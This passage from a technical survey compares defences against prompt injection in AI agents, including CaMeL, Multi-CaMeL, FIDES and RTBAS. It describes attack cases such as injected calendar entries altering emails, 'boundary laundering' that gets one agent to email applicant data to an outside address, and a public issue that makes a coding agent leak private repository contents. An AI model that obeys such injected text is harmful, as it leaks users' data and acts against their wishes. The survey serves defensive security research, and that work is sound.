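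If a program fails, the privileged model writes another. CaMeL first censors the error message, because it might contain untrusted text. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *The LLMbda Calculus* that this censorship has no formal guarantee and that the retries can leak information.

### The schedule request, clean and attacked

Given the request to send today's schedule to John Doe, the privileged model might write the following program, adapted from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of the code-then-execute pattern.

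```
events = read_calendar("today")
schedule = ask_quarantined("Format these entries", events, type=text)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=schedule)
```

When the calendar contains no injected instructions, the interpreter runs the first line because its policy always allows reading. It tags the entries as untrusted because other people can write them, and the formatted schedule inherits the tag. Willison's simple policy for sending email is that the recipient must be trusted. John Doe's address passes this check because it is part of the program, which the privileged model wrote from the user's request alone, so the interpreter sends the email.

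Suppose an attacker has sent the user an invitation whose description contains an instruction to send the schedule to another address. As in any code-then-execute agent, the program is fixed before the agent reads the invitation, so the instruction can affect only the body of the email. The policy check passes as before, and the email still goes to John Doe.

The policy matters when the recipient's address comes from the calendar. If the user asks the agent to send the schedule to whoever is running the nine o'clock meeting, the program needs another line in which the quarantined model finds the organiser's address. An injection can make that model return the attacker's address, which passes the type check because it is a valid email address. But the address is tagged as coming from a calendar entry, so the policy for sending email blocks the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*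 (2025) gives an altered recipient as a typical case that CaMeL's capabilities block.

The real organiser's address also comes from the calendar, so the same rule would block a legitimate request. Willison's version therefore allows the email if the address is already trusted under the user's policies. If the organiser is new to the user, the system has to ask the user first.

| What the planted entry tries to do | What stops it |
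|---|---|
| Add a second email to the plan | The program is complete before the entry arrives |
| Replace an address written in the program | The quarantined model cannot edit the program |
| Replace an address that the program takes from the calendar | The policy for sending email |
| Return a sentence where the program expects an address | The type check |
| Change the body of the email | Nothing |

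A policy could also require the body to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a schedule, because every schedule consists of calendar entries.

Other policies use the list of permitted readers. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the usual way to combine such lists. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text derived from both. An email policy can then require that every recipient be allowed to read the email's contents. Applied strictly, this policy would also block the honest schedule if that schedule included a meeting to which John Doe was not invited. Kolluri and colleagues avoid the problem by also allowing an email when only trusted data determined whether to send it and to whom.

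### The older meaning of "capability"

The word "capability" has had another meaning in computer security since the 1960s. Narisetty and colleagues define it as an unforgeable token that names an object and carries rights to it. A program can open a file only if it holds the token for that file, whichever user started the program. This removes ambient authority, the blanket permission that programs normally inherit from their user. An email assistant built on such tokens might hold only one for writing to John Doe, so it could not email anyone else.

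In CaMeL, capabilities are tags attached to data. The policy uses the schedule's tag to allow or refuse a tool call involving the schedule, but the tag itself doesn't grant anyone permission to do anything. CaMeL's capabilities are therefore closer to the labels of information-flow control than to the older capability tokens.

The two ideas are still related because both work only if an attacker cannot forge the token or the tag. Garby and colleagues suggest treating an old-style token as a special kind of trusted label that a tool requires before it runs.

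### What CaMeL achieved on AgentDojo

In the CaMeL paper's main result, as Narisetty and colleagues report it, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from the security firm SentinelAI, gives a lower completion rate of 67% and does not name the model.

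AgentDojo counted two attacks on CaMeL as successful. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring code matched the quoted text and recorded an attack.

The comparison with the undefended agent is unfair to CaMeL in one respect. Kolluri and colleagues point out that studies of such defences usually count a task as failed if it needs a step the policy doesn't allow, even though a user might have approved that step. The undefended agent runs every step without asking anyone. CaMeL's score therefore measures only what it can do without human help.

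Garby and colleagues obtained much worse results when they ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking suite, with three attempts at each of the 16 tasks. With no attack and the policies off, CaMeL solved 66.7% of the tasks on GPT-5.2 and 70.8% on Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it solved 37.5% on both models. They were testing a competitor to their own system, and with so few tasks the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points. But they also cite another group's test on the Slack suite, in which CaMeL with policies solved only 7 of 21 tasks.

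Policies make some tasks impossible, such as the bill-paying task from AgentDojo. The payee and the amount come from an untrusted file, but the payment tool requires trusted details, so the interpreter blocks the payment even if the bill is genuine.

The policies stopped few additional attacks in exchange for this loss of utility. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 attacked runs that finished, compared with none of 588 with them on. In about two thirds of the banking cases, the attack needs a tool or file that the program for the user's task would never use, such as a transfer when the user only wants a summary of recent transactions. CaMeL stops these attacks without any policy because it writes the program first. But AgentDojo's attackers did not know what defence they faced. An attacker who knew that an agent ran CaMeL without policies would target the values the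 program handles, such as the payee's account number, which the policies protect.

In Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, the privileged model can state in the program that a particular piece of untrusted data will count as trusted. The model must decide on this form of endorsement before the agent reads any real data. With policies always on, Randori solved 75% of the banking tasks on GPT-5.2. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs across three models, both in a case where the agent had to pay according to a file that the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, the agent blocked that attack but solved fewer tasks. Endorsement lets the agent pay a bill by treating it as trusted, but the agent then treats a forged bill as trusted too. Nothing in the system stops the privileged model from endorsing too much.

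### Who writes the policies

CaMeL requires someone to write a policy for every tool as a Python function. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools would soon have duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody audits as a whole. They recommend a dedicated language for access rules, in which developers write a rule such as "share only within the company" once and reuse it for many tools.

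They also propose matching the rules to the risk of each action. Reading the calendar would need only a basic check. Moving one of the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if any detail came from untrusted data, and sending email or money would need the full check and stronger proof that the user approves. This sounds sensible, but they did not test it on CaMeL.

The CaMeL paper lists the work of specifying and maintaining security policies among the system's main limitations. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that makes end users think about such policies, because he finds them hard to get right himself. He would prefer well-chosen defaults and a clear interface. But under strict defaults, a user who has to approve every unfamiliar address may stop reading the requests.

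Kolluri and colleagues identify a more avoidable cause of refusals. The privileged model writes its program without information about the policies, so it might, for example, take an address from an incoming email when the same address is in the user's own contacts. The policy would then needlessly refuse a correct program.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

A CaMeL program can contain conditions, so it can respond to what the agent reads if the privileged model has foreseen the possibilities. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model can check whether the email is a request and extract the date and time. Untrusted data then determines whether the agent changes the calendar, which CaMeL addresses by asking the user.

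Writing a program is much harder when the text determines what kind of step comes next. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list of ten items. The privileged model cannot write a program for the items because it does not know what they are. An ordinary agent would read the list and work through it, but CaMeL's plan cannot depend on results that arrive while the program is running. Bug reports cause the same difficulty.

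In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of the runs without policies, the privileged model wrote a loop that went through the file's instructions, with a branch for each available tool. The program was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but it could carry out any instructions in the file, so the injections there succeeded. Garby and colleagues had classed these attacks as ones that the architecture should stop by itself, but only the policies can protect a program this general.

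Even routine tasks are harder for CaMeL because its privileged model must write code to process a tool's output before that output exists. An ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its format, but with CaMeL, developers have to describe the exact format of each tool's results in advance. CaMeL's designers had to add such descriptions to AgentDojo before they could test the system.

### Multi-CaMeL: passing data between agents

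CaMeL protects a single agent, but developers increasingly divide work among several. An orchestrator delegates parts of the user's request to specialist agents, which it calls as tools. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that an injection can take over such a system even when every agent runs CaMeL.

In the schedule example, one agent might read the calendar and another send the email. The orchestrator's program gets the entries from the calendar agent without passing them to the orchestrator's own privileged model. It then pastes them into a request for the email agent to send John Doe the schedule. Because the email agent treats the orchestrator as its user, its privileged model receives the whole request as trusted, including any text that an attacker has put in the calendar. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because the data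 loses its untrusted status as it passes between agents.

The demonstration used three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained an injection. The orchestrator and the database agent wrote the same programs as they did without the attack, but the notification agent added a step to its program that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

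Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the weakness is general. If users can ask for tasks in which one agent passes a tool's output to another as part of an instruction, any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data is vulnerable.

Multi-CaMeL splits every call from one agent to another into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the message but not the contents of the variables, which its program fetches by name at run time. To send John Doe the schedule, for example, the message would ask the email agent to send him the contents of a variable, which would hold the calendar entries.

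The orchestrator is instructed to keep the two apart, but it might not comply, so the interpreter enforces the separation. It refuses a call if the message depends on the output of any tool. It also keeps the tags on the variables, so a policy in the email agent can still depend on the schedule's source (the calendar) and on who may read it.

The first of these checks makes Multi-CaMeL more dependent on accurate dependency tracking than the original CaMeL. A single CaMeL agent follows its program even without policies or tags, but in Multi-CaMeL, untrusted text can reach another agent's privileged model if the interpreter fails to record that a message depends on a tool's output. CaMeL's interpreter is known to miss some dependencies.

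To test the system, Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt AgentDojo as MultiAgentDojo, in which an orchestrator delegates each task to two to four specialists. They ran 949 attack cases per model in each configuration, with no policies, and measured these attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
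| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

About nine attacks in 4,745 cases succeeded against individual CaMeL agents. All of them used boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped them all. The benchmark is a weak test, though, because GPT-5.5 resisted all its attacks without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work on that model. The demonstration with the applicant database is better evidence than these results that the problem is real, and the rule about messages gives more reason to expect Multi-CaMeL to solve it.

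The utility tests also included AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks in which an orchestrator works with four specialist agents. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Most of the loss therefore comes from CaMeL itself, and stronger models seem to lose less. The loss would probably be larger with policies switched on, as it was in the banking tests.

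Most failures occurred because an agent had committed to a program before it saw the data. Some tasks turned out to need a step that the program did not include. In others, a specialist could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the orchestrator's program continued as normal.

The proof and the tests cover only hierarchies in which each specialist answers to one parent. Agents that share a memory or message each other directly have no single point where an interpreter could separate instructions from data. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave these systems to future work.

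## Information-flow labels and the FIDES planner

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique developed in the 1970s for systems with many users. The software labels each piece of data, works out a label for anything made from that data, and checks the labels before allowing an action. Microsoft researchers applied the technique to agents in 2025 with a system called FIDES. The company added FIDES to its Agent Framework for developers in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

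CaMeL fixes its program before it reads any tool results, whereas FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model picks each tool call after the previous one has returned. In FIDES, labels determine how much of each result the model sees and which calls it can still make afterwards.

### Denning's lattice model

Access control decides whether a program may open a file, but not where the program may send what it has read. On a military computer, a program with clearance for secret files could copy one of them into an unclassified file. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, described mathematically what a system must check to prevent this. Every file, variable or user belongs to a security class, and a relation between the classes defines where information may flow. In papers on agents, A ⊑ B means that information in class A may flow into class B, so B is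 at least as restrictive as A.

If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, the relation must also allow a flow from A to C, because a program could move the data there through B.

Data derived from several sources also needs a class. Denning showed that for sources with classes A and B, this must be the least upper bound, or join, of the two, written A ⊔ B. The join must be at least as restrictive as both A and B. Otherwise, a program that may not copy a secret number into a file could add zero to it and write the sum there. The join should also be no more restrictive than necessary. If data from A and data from B may each flow into a class C, a program could copy both into C and combine them there, so their combination must be allowed to flow into C too. A finite set of classes with such joins and a lowest class is a lattice.

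Denning notes that if every operation respects the flow relation, so does any sequence of operations. A guard can therefore check an agent's tool calls one at a time.

### Labels for an agent's data

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. The join of T and U is U, so text derived from both the user's request and a stranger's email is untrusted.

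The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. A smaller set is more restrictive, so R₁ ⊑ R₂ means that R₁ contains everyone in R₂. The join of two reader sets is their intersection. For the two documents from the discussion of CaMeL, this gives:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A may not read the combined text because it could reveal the second document, and D may not read it because it could reveal the first. The set {B} would also be safe, but it would exclude C unnecessarily, so {B, C} is the least upper bound.

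An integrity label can also be the set of everyone who may have written the data. The join of two such labels is their union. If A, B and C can edit one document and B, C and D can edit another, any of the four may have contributed to a text based on both.

Reader sets can prevent leaks even when there is no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer the emails in his inbox. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

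The two labels form a pair such as (U, {Alex}), and the software joins each part separately. The lowest pair marks trusted data that everyone may read, and the highest marks untrusted data that nobody may read.

### The two policies

A tool call has one label for the decision to make the call and one for each argument. The decision takes the label of the model's context, which is all the input from which the model generated the call. A policy sets an upper limit on each label. Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, consider two policies sufficient for most practical purposes.

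- Trusted action: the decision's integrity label must be T. The policy can require the same of particular arguments, such as the payee of a bank transfer.
- Permitted flow: if a call sends data with the reader set S to the recipients R, every member of R must also be in S. In lattice notation, S ⊑ R.

Consequential actions such as deleting a file must satisfy the trusted-action policy. Tools that send data out must satisfy either that policy or the one that requires every recipient to be allowed to read the data. An injection can't have caused a call made in a trusted context, and the software assumes that the user wants to share the data. In an untrusted context, an injection may have caused the call, but the second policy ensures that it reveals nothing the recipients weren't already allowed to read. Calls that only read data need no check.

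Microsoft applies these rules to a known attack on coding assistants. An attacker opens an issue in a public code repository that asks for information from a private one. An agent working on the issue fetches the private information and posts it as a public comment. With labels, the context becomes untrusted when the agent reads the issue and private when it reads the private repository. The comment then fails both policies, so the software blocks it.

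The permitted-flow policy limits what an injected call can leak, but does not by itself prevent prompt injection. The call can still send false or unwanted information to someone allowed to receive it.

### The schedule request with a basic planner

A basic planner puts every tool result into the model's context, as in the ordinary agent loop. Suppose the user has two meetings today, one with John Doe and one with both John Doe and Ana, and the software counts the people invited to a meeting as its readers. The planner handles the request to send John Doe the schedule as follows.

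1. The context contains only the user's request and the developer's instructions. Its label is (T, everyone).
2. The model calls the calendar tool, which needs no check.
3. The entries come back as untrusted, because other people can write invitations. Their reader sets are {user, John} and {user, John, Ana}, and the join is {user, John}.
4. The software adds the entries to the context, whose label becomes (U, {user, John}).
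5. The model generates an email to John Doe. The decision, the address and the body all take the label of the context.

The email fails the trusted-action policy because the model decided to send it after reading untrusted data. John Doe's address was in the user's request, but the planner labels it untrusted too. Nobody can trace exactly which parts of a language model's input influenced its output, so the planner labels the output as if all of them did. The email still goes out because John Doe is allowed to read both entries, which satisfies the permitted-flow policy.

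An injection in one of the entries could make the model address the email to an outsider. The outsider isn't in {user, John}, so this call fails both policies. An injected call to delete tomorrow's meetings also fails, because deletion requires a trusted context. But the injection could still make the agent send John Doe a false schedule.

The permitted-flow policy is also fragile, since a single meeting without John Doe would shrink the label to {user} and block the legitimate email. An attacker could cause this by sending the user an invitation that leaves John Doe out, even if the model ignored any instructions in it.

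### How FIDES keeps the context trusted

FIDES avoids this problem by keeping untrusted data out of the context. Like CaMeL, it follows the dual LLM pattern and stores the data in variables, but only if adding the data would raise the context's label. In short form, the planner works like this:

```
context = instructions and user's request
L = (trusted, everyone)

repeat:
    step = model(context)              # the step has label L
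    if step is a final answer:
        return it
    if step is inspect(x):
        add the content of x to context
        L = L ⊔ label(x)
        continue
    replace variable names in the arguments
        with the stored values and their labels
    if the policy refuses the call:
        add the refusal to context
        continue
    for each field in the tool's result:
        if label(field) ⊑ L:
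            add the field to context
        else:
            store it in a new variable
            add only the variable's name to context
```

For the schedule request, the calendar entries go into one variable and the quarantined model's formatted message goes into another, whose label is at least as restrictive as that of the entries. The planner then calls the email tool with John Doe's address and the name of the second variable.

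The software inserts the message just before it checks the call. The decision and the address are trusted. The body is untrusted, but the trusted-action policy allows that, so the email goes out even if the schedule includes a meeting without John Doe. As with CaMeL, an injection can still alter the message.

Because FIDES checks each field separately, the model can see part of a result. With an email, for example, it might see the arrival time, which the mail server sets, but not the subject or body. A later step can then depend on the arrival time without making the context untrusted.

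The model can also read a variable's full content. This raises the label of the context for the rest of the task, so later calls may violate the policies. The designers proved that the labels enforce explicit secrecy, which covers data that a call passes on directly but not what an observer could infer from the choice of calls.

### Revealing one answer from a variable

Sometimes the planner needs only one fact from the hidden data. Suppose the user wants to send John Doe the schedule only if it includes a meeting with a client. The planner can query the quarantined model for whether there is such a meeting and specify a fixed output schema, in this case yes or no. Constrained decoding enforces the schema by preventing the model from generating any token that would break it. The planner then opens the variable that contains the answer and sends the schedule if the answer is yes.

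Strictly speaking, the answer is untrusted, and reading it makes the context untrusted too. FIDES therefore adds the data's type to the label and orders types by how much information they can carry, from a yes/no answer through a choice from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then allow a consequential action after the planner reads an untrusted yes or no, but refuse it after untrusted free text. An attacker who controls the yes/no answer can make the agent send or withhold the schedule, but can't choose another recipient.

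A yes/no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from eight options carries three. The label records the type of answer but not the number of answers. The join of two yes/no labels is another yes/no label, so the label stays the same even after the planner reads twenty such answers, which together carry up to twenty bits. A policy for FIDES would therefore also need to limit the number of answers, as the type-based design by Jacob and colleagues does.

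### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

The FIDES paper classifies tasks by whether the agent can choose its tool calls without knowing the data's contents. In a data-independent task, the user's request determines the sequence of calls. For example, if the user asks the agent to send John Doe the schedule, it reads the calendar and sends an email whatever the entries contain. In a data-dependent task, the next call depends on what an earlier one returned. For example, the user might ask the agent to send the schedule only if it includes a client meeting.

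Many data-independent tasks still need a language model to process untrusted text, for example to summarise it. The simpler variable-passing planner stores untrusted results in variables but has no quarantined model, so it can forward an email but not summarise it. The table shows which planners can complete each type of task if only trusted data may determine the choice of calls, and how many of AgentDojo's 97 tasks the designers assign to each type.

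| Type of task | Example | AgentDojo tasks | Basic planner | Variable-passing planner | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent, no text processing | Forward the latest three emails to a colleague | 26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data-independent, with text processing | Send a colleague a summary of the three emails | 51 | No | No | Yes |
| Data-dependent | Add a meeting to the calendar if one of the emails asks for it | 20 | No | No | Only if the policy accepts a yes/no answer or a choice from a list |

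A fixed list of answers can cover varied tasks. The quarantined model could read an email and choose whether to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email, and the planner would then make the matching tool calls. A to-do list emailed by a stranger is harder because nobody can list all the possible items in advance. FIDES can open the email, read the items and carry out those that need no trusted context. Any item that involves a payment or a deletion will fail the policy.

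### What the AgentDojo tests found

The designers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. They left out constrained decoding because they found most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it. The results therefore provide no evidence on whether it is safe to act on a yes-or-no answer taken from untrusted data.

The FIDES designers tested security with the most effective of AgentDojo's built-in attacks, which assumes that the attacker knows the agent's tools. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, the attack succeeded 152 times against the basic planner and 21 times against FIDES. Disabling unneeded tools, the early defence that Debenedetti and colleagues included in AgentDojo, let through 20 attacks. The 21 attacks on FIDES succeeded because, without checks, nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and following the instructions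 in it. With checks on, the designers counted no successful injections against any of their planners, including the basic one.

AgentDojo's scoring code recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on. FIDES's designers discounted them after reading the runs, because the code sometimes counts calls that the policy blocked and also counts actions that the policies allow, such as creating a calendar event without guests. The designers also excluded attacks that only change the text of an answer, for example to recommend a particular place to a traveller. These attacks mislead the user, although they don't change which tools the agent calls or leak data.

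The policies in these tests were also weaker than the trusted-action policy can be, because they did not check the integrity of a call's arguments. Paying a bill from a file is data-independent, so FIDES can have the quarantined model find the payee and the amount, then make the payment from a trusted context. The policy would allow this even if an attacker had changed the payee's account number in the file. CaMeL's policy blocks such a payment whether or not the file has been tampered with. Requiring a trusted payee would give FIDES the same protection, but it would then also block the genuine payments and complete fewer tasks, as CaMeL does.

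The designers report that, with policy checks on and no attack, FIDES had 8% higher utility than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% higher with o1. The per-suite results show that these are percentage-point differences. The last column gives the share of data-independent tasks, which the designers treat as the ideal result under their policies.

| Suite | Basic, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic, o1 | FIDES, o1 | Data-independent tasks |
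|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% | 95.0% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 90.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Average of suites | 41.9% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% | 74.6% |

In relative terms, FIDES solved about 19% more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 37% more with o1. The averages give each suite the same weight, although the workspace suite has 40 tasks and the banking suite has 16. Weighting every task equally raises the gain with GPT-4o to about 11 percentage points and barely changes the gain with o1.

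The basic planner did better in the travel suite, where many tools may run in an untrusted context as long as they leak nothing. FIDES gained little from its variables there, and GPT-4o often used them incorrectly. With o1, FIDES matched the ideal score in banking and nearly matched it in Slack, but scored more than 20 points below it in the other two suites.

Lucky guesses also account for some of the GPT-4o successes. The designers classified every travel task as requiring a model to read untrusted text, which the variable-passing planner can't do. Yet with checks on, this planner solved 44% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 4% with o1. The designers found that it had sometimes guessed, such as by recommending the right hotel without seeing any reviews. Some of FIDES's successes with GPT-4o may also be guesses.

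With policy checks off, FIDES with o1 had a task completion rate 6.3 percentage points lower than the basic planner's. This gap reflects only the effect of working with variables, and it was 23.7 points with GPT-4o. With checks on, FIDES with o1 scored about 23 points below the undefended basic planner, which solved an average of 84.0% of tasks across the suites. Like CaMeL's results, these scores were measured without human approval of blocked calls.

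Attacks hardly affected FIDES's ability to do the user's task. With GPT-4o and checks enabled, its average utility was about 50% both with and without an attack. The basic planner's utility dropped from 20.0% to 9.5% under attack in the Slack suite. In a later test with the same policies on OpenAI's o3-mini, Kolluri and colleagues found that FIDES completed 50.1% of the tasks without human approval, while a basic planner with labels completed 35.5%.

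In many of the failures, the policies worked as intended. Several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which makes the context untrusted before the agent can schedule a payment or change the user's details. Other failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, GPT-4o made the context untrusted by fetching the list of channels, although the user had already named the channel. PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES, aims to prevent such mistakes by giving the planner information about labels and policies.

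### Where the labels come from

FIDES depends on data being labelled correctly when it enters the system. If the software labels an attacker's email as trusted, FIDES puts the text straight into the context, and any call the injection causes satisfies the trusted-action policy. Labelling trusted data as untrusted does not let an attack through, but it causes over-defence. The join can't correct either mistake, because it only combines the labels it receives.

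AgentDojo has no labels, so the FIDES designers added them. They labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. If an attack used the body of one email, for example, they treated all email bodies as untrusted. This provides a clear baseline, but it guarantees that the labels are correct for every attack in the test, while someone who deploys an agent doesn't know in advance where attackers will write.

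One banking task shows how hard it can be to choose labels. The user asks the agent to change the password if there is a suspicious transaction. The designers had labelled the amounts and dates of transactions as trusted and the descriptions as untrusted. GPT-4o judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and it changed the password without opening the description. The policy allowed this. But an outsider who sends the user money chooses the amount, so they could have triggered the password change even though a number can't contain an instruction.

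FIDES infers the readers of an email from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have forwarded it to others. Mail servers can authenticate the sender's address, which would justify labelling the address as trusted. Without that label, FIDES failed a task in which the user wanted a password reset link from the inbox, because the planner could not distinguish a genuine sender's link from an attacker's. Even an authenticated sender may paste a stranger's text into an email, so a trusted address doesn't make the body trustworthy.

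The service that supplies the data can also supply the labels. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the results of its tools for agents. Files and issues from public repositories are labelled public and untrusted, and those from private repositories private and trusted. The rule is easy to apply because GitHub already records which repositories are public, but it is coarse. It labels a developer's own files in a public repository as untrusted, which may block harmless work. It would also label third-party code in a private repository as trusted, even if that code contained an injection.

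Many tools supply no labels, so Microsoft proposes cautious defaults based on each tool's description. Results from a tool that reaches the open internet are untrusted, and results from a tool that requires a login are private. The software also assumes that everything in a tool's arguments may reappear in its result. These defaults are safe as long as the description is accurate, but they label more of the agent's data as untrusted or private than necessary. To get more precise labels, a developer must write a function for each tool that computes the result's label from the arguments' labels.

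Labels must also persist when data is stored. If an agent saves a summary of a stranger's email to a file and reads the file the next day, the summary should still be labelled untrusted. FIDES's formal model handles this by labelling every location a tool writes to. An ordinary file service may not keep these labels, and the software might then label the summary as the user's own text.

The FIDES paper suggests that a system could check a document with an injection classifier and relabel it as trusted if the classifier finds nothing. This would let the agent complete more tasks, but the paper warns against relying on it too heavily. If an attacker got past the classifier, the injected text would enter the planner's context with a trusted label. Nasr and colleagues got past all four filters they tested.

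## Runtime guards that estimate which data influenced a tool call

CaMeL and FIDES hide untrusted data from the planning model. In the ordinary agent loop, the model reads tool results directly, and the untrusted label soon spreads to actions that don't depend on the untrusted data. Suppose a user asks what is on her calendar today, then asks the agent to email John Doe that she will be ten minutes late. The email needs nothing from the calendar, but the calendar entries are still in the model's context, so the software labels the email untrusted. A policy that requires a trusted context then blocks the email and every later consequential action in the conversation.

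Researchers call this over-tainting or label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes propagating labels through language models as an open problem. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring each input's influence instead of assuming that every input had some. The method slightly perturbs the numerical representation of each stretch of input and records how much the model's output probabilities change. If they barely change, that stretch carries little information into the output, so a policy could disregard it.

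A runtime guard is software outside the model that checks each proposed tool call before it runs. Several guards estimate which inputs influenced a call, so they can ignore the labels of the rest. These estimates can be wrong, and the consequences depend largely on whether the guard also removes the inputs whose labels it ignores.

### Regenerating the output without the untrusted input

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) describe an early version of the idea in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. Their method looks for the most permissive label an output could have without losing much quality. A label is more permissive if it allows more uses of the data, so "trusted" is more permissive than "untrusted".

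1. The model writes an output from the prompt and all the documents in its context.
2. The software considers each more permissive label in turn and keeps only the documents that this label allows.
3. It measures how well the model could have predicted the original output from the remaining documents.
4. If the fit is almost as good as before, the model writes a new output from those documents alone, and the new output gets the more permissive label.

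The test in the third step is

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

where x is the prompt, y the original output, C the full set of documents, C′ the reduced set and λ the tolerated loss. U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text, so a higher U means a better fit.

The last step makes the method safe because the model writes the new output without the untrusted document, so the output can't reflect it. Relabelling the original output as trusted would be unsafe, since the document might have influenced it in a way the test missed. Because the output is regenerated, a badly chosen λ can reduce its quality without making its label false.

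The method also avoids testing every combination of documents. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, but if the only labels are trusted and untrusted, the method has to try only one alternative, the trusted documents alone. The search is certain to find all the best labels only if extra documents never make the output worse, which isn't always true of language models. When the search misses a better label, the output keeps a stricter one than necessary.

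On three datasets, Siddiqui and colleagues found the exact label in at least 75% of cases. In over 85% of cases involving conversations with an agent, their label was more permissive than the one the model predicted by introspection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the FIDES paper, notes that FIDES could support this approach, although its designers did not include it.

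### RTBAS: screen, redact, check

In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned selective labelling into a guard for agents. They objected that the earlier search would need 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of labels, and that it only labelled a response, without checking a policy or asking the user.

RTBAS divides the agent's history into regions, such as the body of one email, each with an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The developer supplies the labels and a policy that sets the most restrictive label under which each tool may run.

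1. A screener selects the regions that are relevant to the next step.
2. The software joins their labels into a single label, L.
3. It redacts every region whose label is more restrictive than L allows.
4. The model generates its next tool call from the redacted history.
5. The software compares L with the tool's policy. If the policy allows L, the call runs. Otherwise the user has to approve it.
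6. The tool's result enters the history with its own label joined with L.

For the message about being late, the screener should select only the user's latest request. L is then trusted and public, the software redacts the calendar entries, and the agent sends the email without asking the user to confirm. For the request to send John Doe the schedule, the model needs the entries to write the email, so L becomes untrusted. A policy that reserves email for trusted contexts then still requires the user's approval, because RTBAS removes only the confirmations that irrelevant data would have caused.

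Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. In the first, a judge model reads the history, divided into numbered regions, and lists the ones that matter. In the second, the agent writes a preliminary message, and a small open model estimates how much harder each word of it would be to predict without each part of the input. A small neural network then uses these scores to decide whether each region matters. They trained the network on 40 AgentDojo cases, and it classified 81% of the test data correctly.

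An 81% accurate classifier would be a poor guard on its own. Another weakness is that the judge model reads text that an attacker may have written. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, a study of privacy defences, that a model that enforces a rule by judging such text is itself exposed to attack.

Redaction limits the damage from both problems. If an injection makes the screener treat all untrusted regions as irrelevant, the software removes them, including the injection, before the model generates the call. If the screener selects any untrusted region, L becomes untrusted and the policy applies to the call that follows. Either way, the injection cannot cause a call that breaks the policy without the user's approval. The attacker can still influence the choice of L, and so withhold data the agent needs or trigger unnecessary confirmations.

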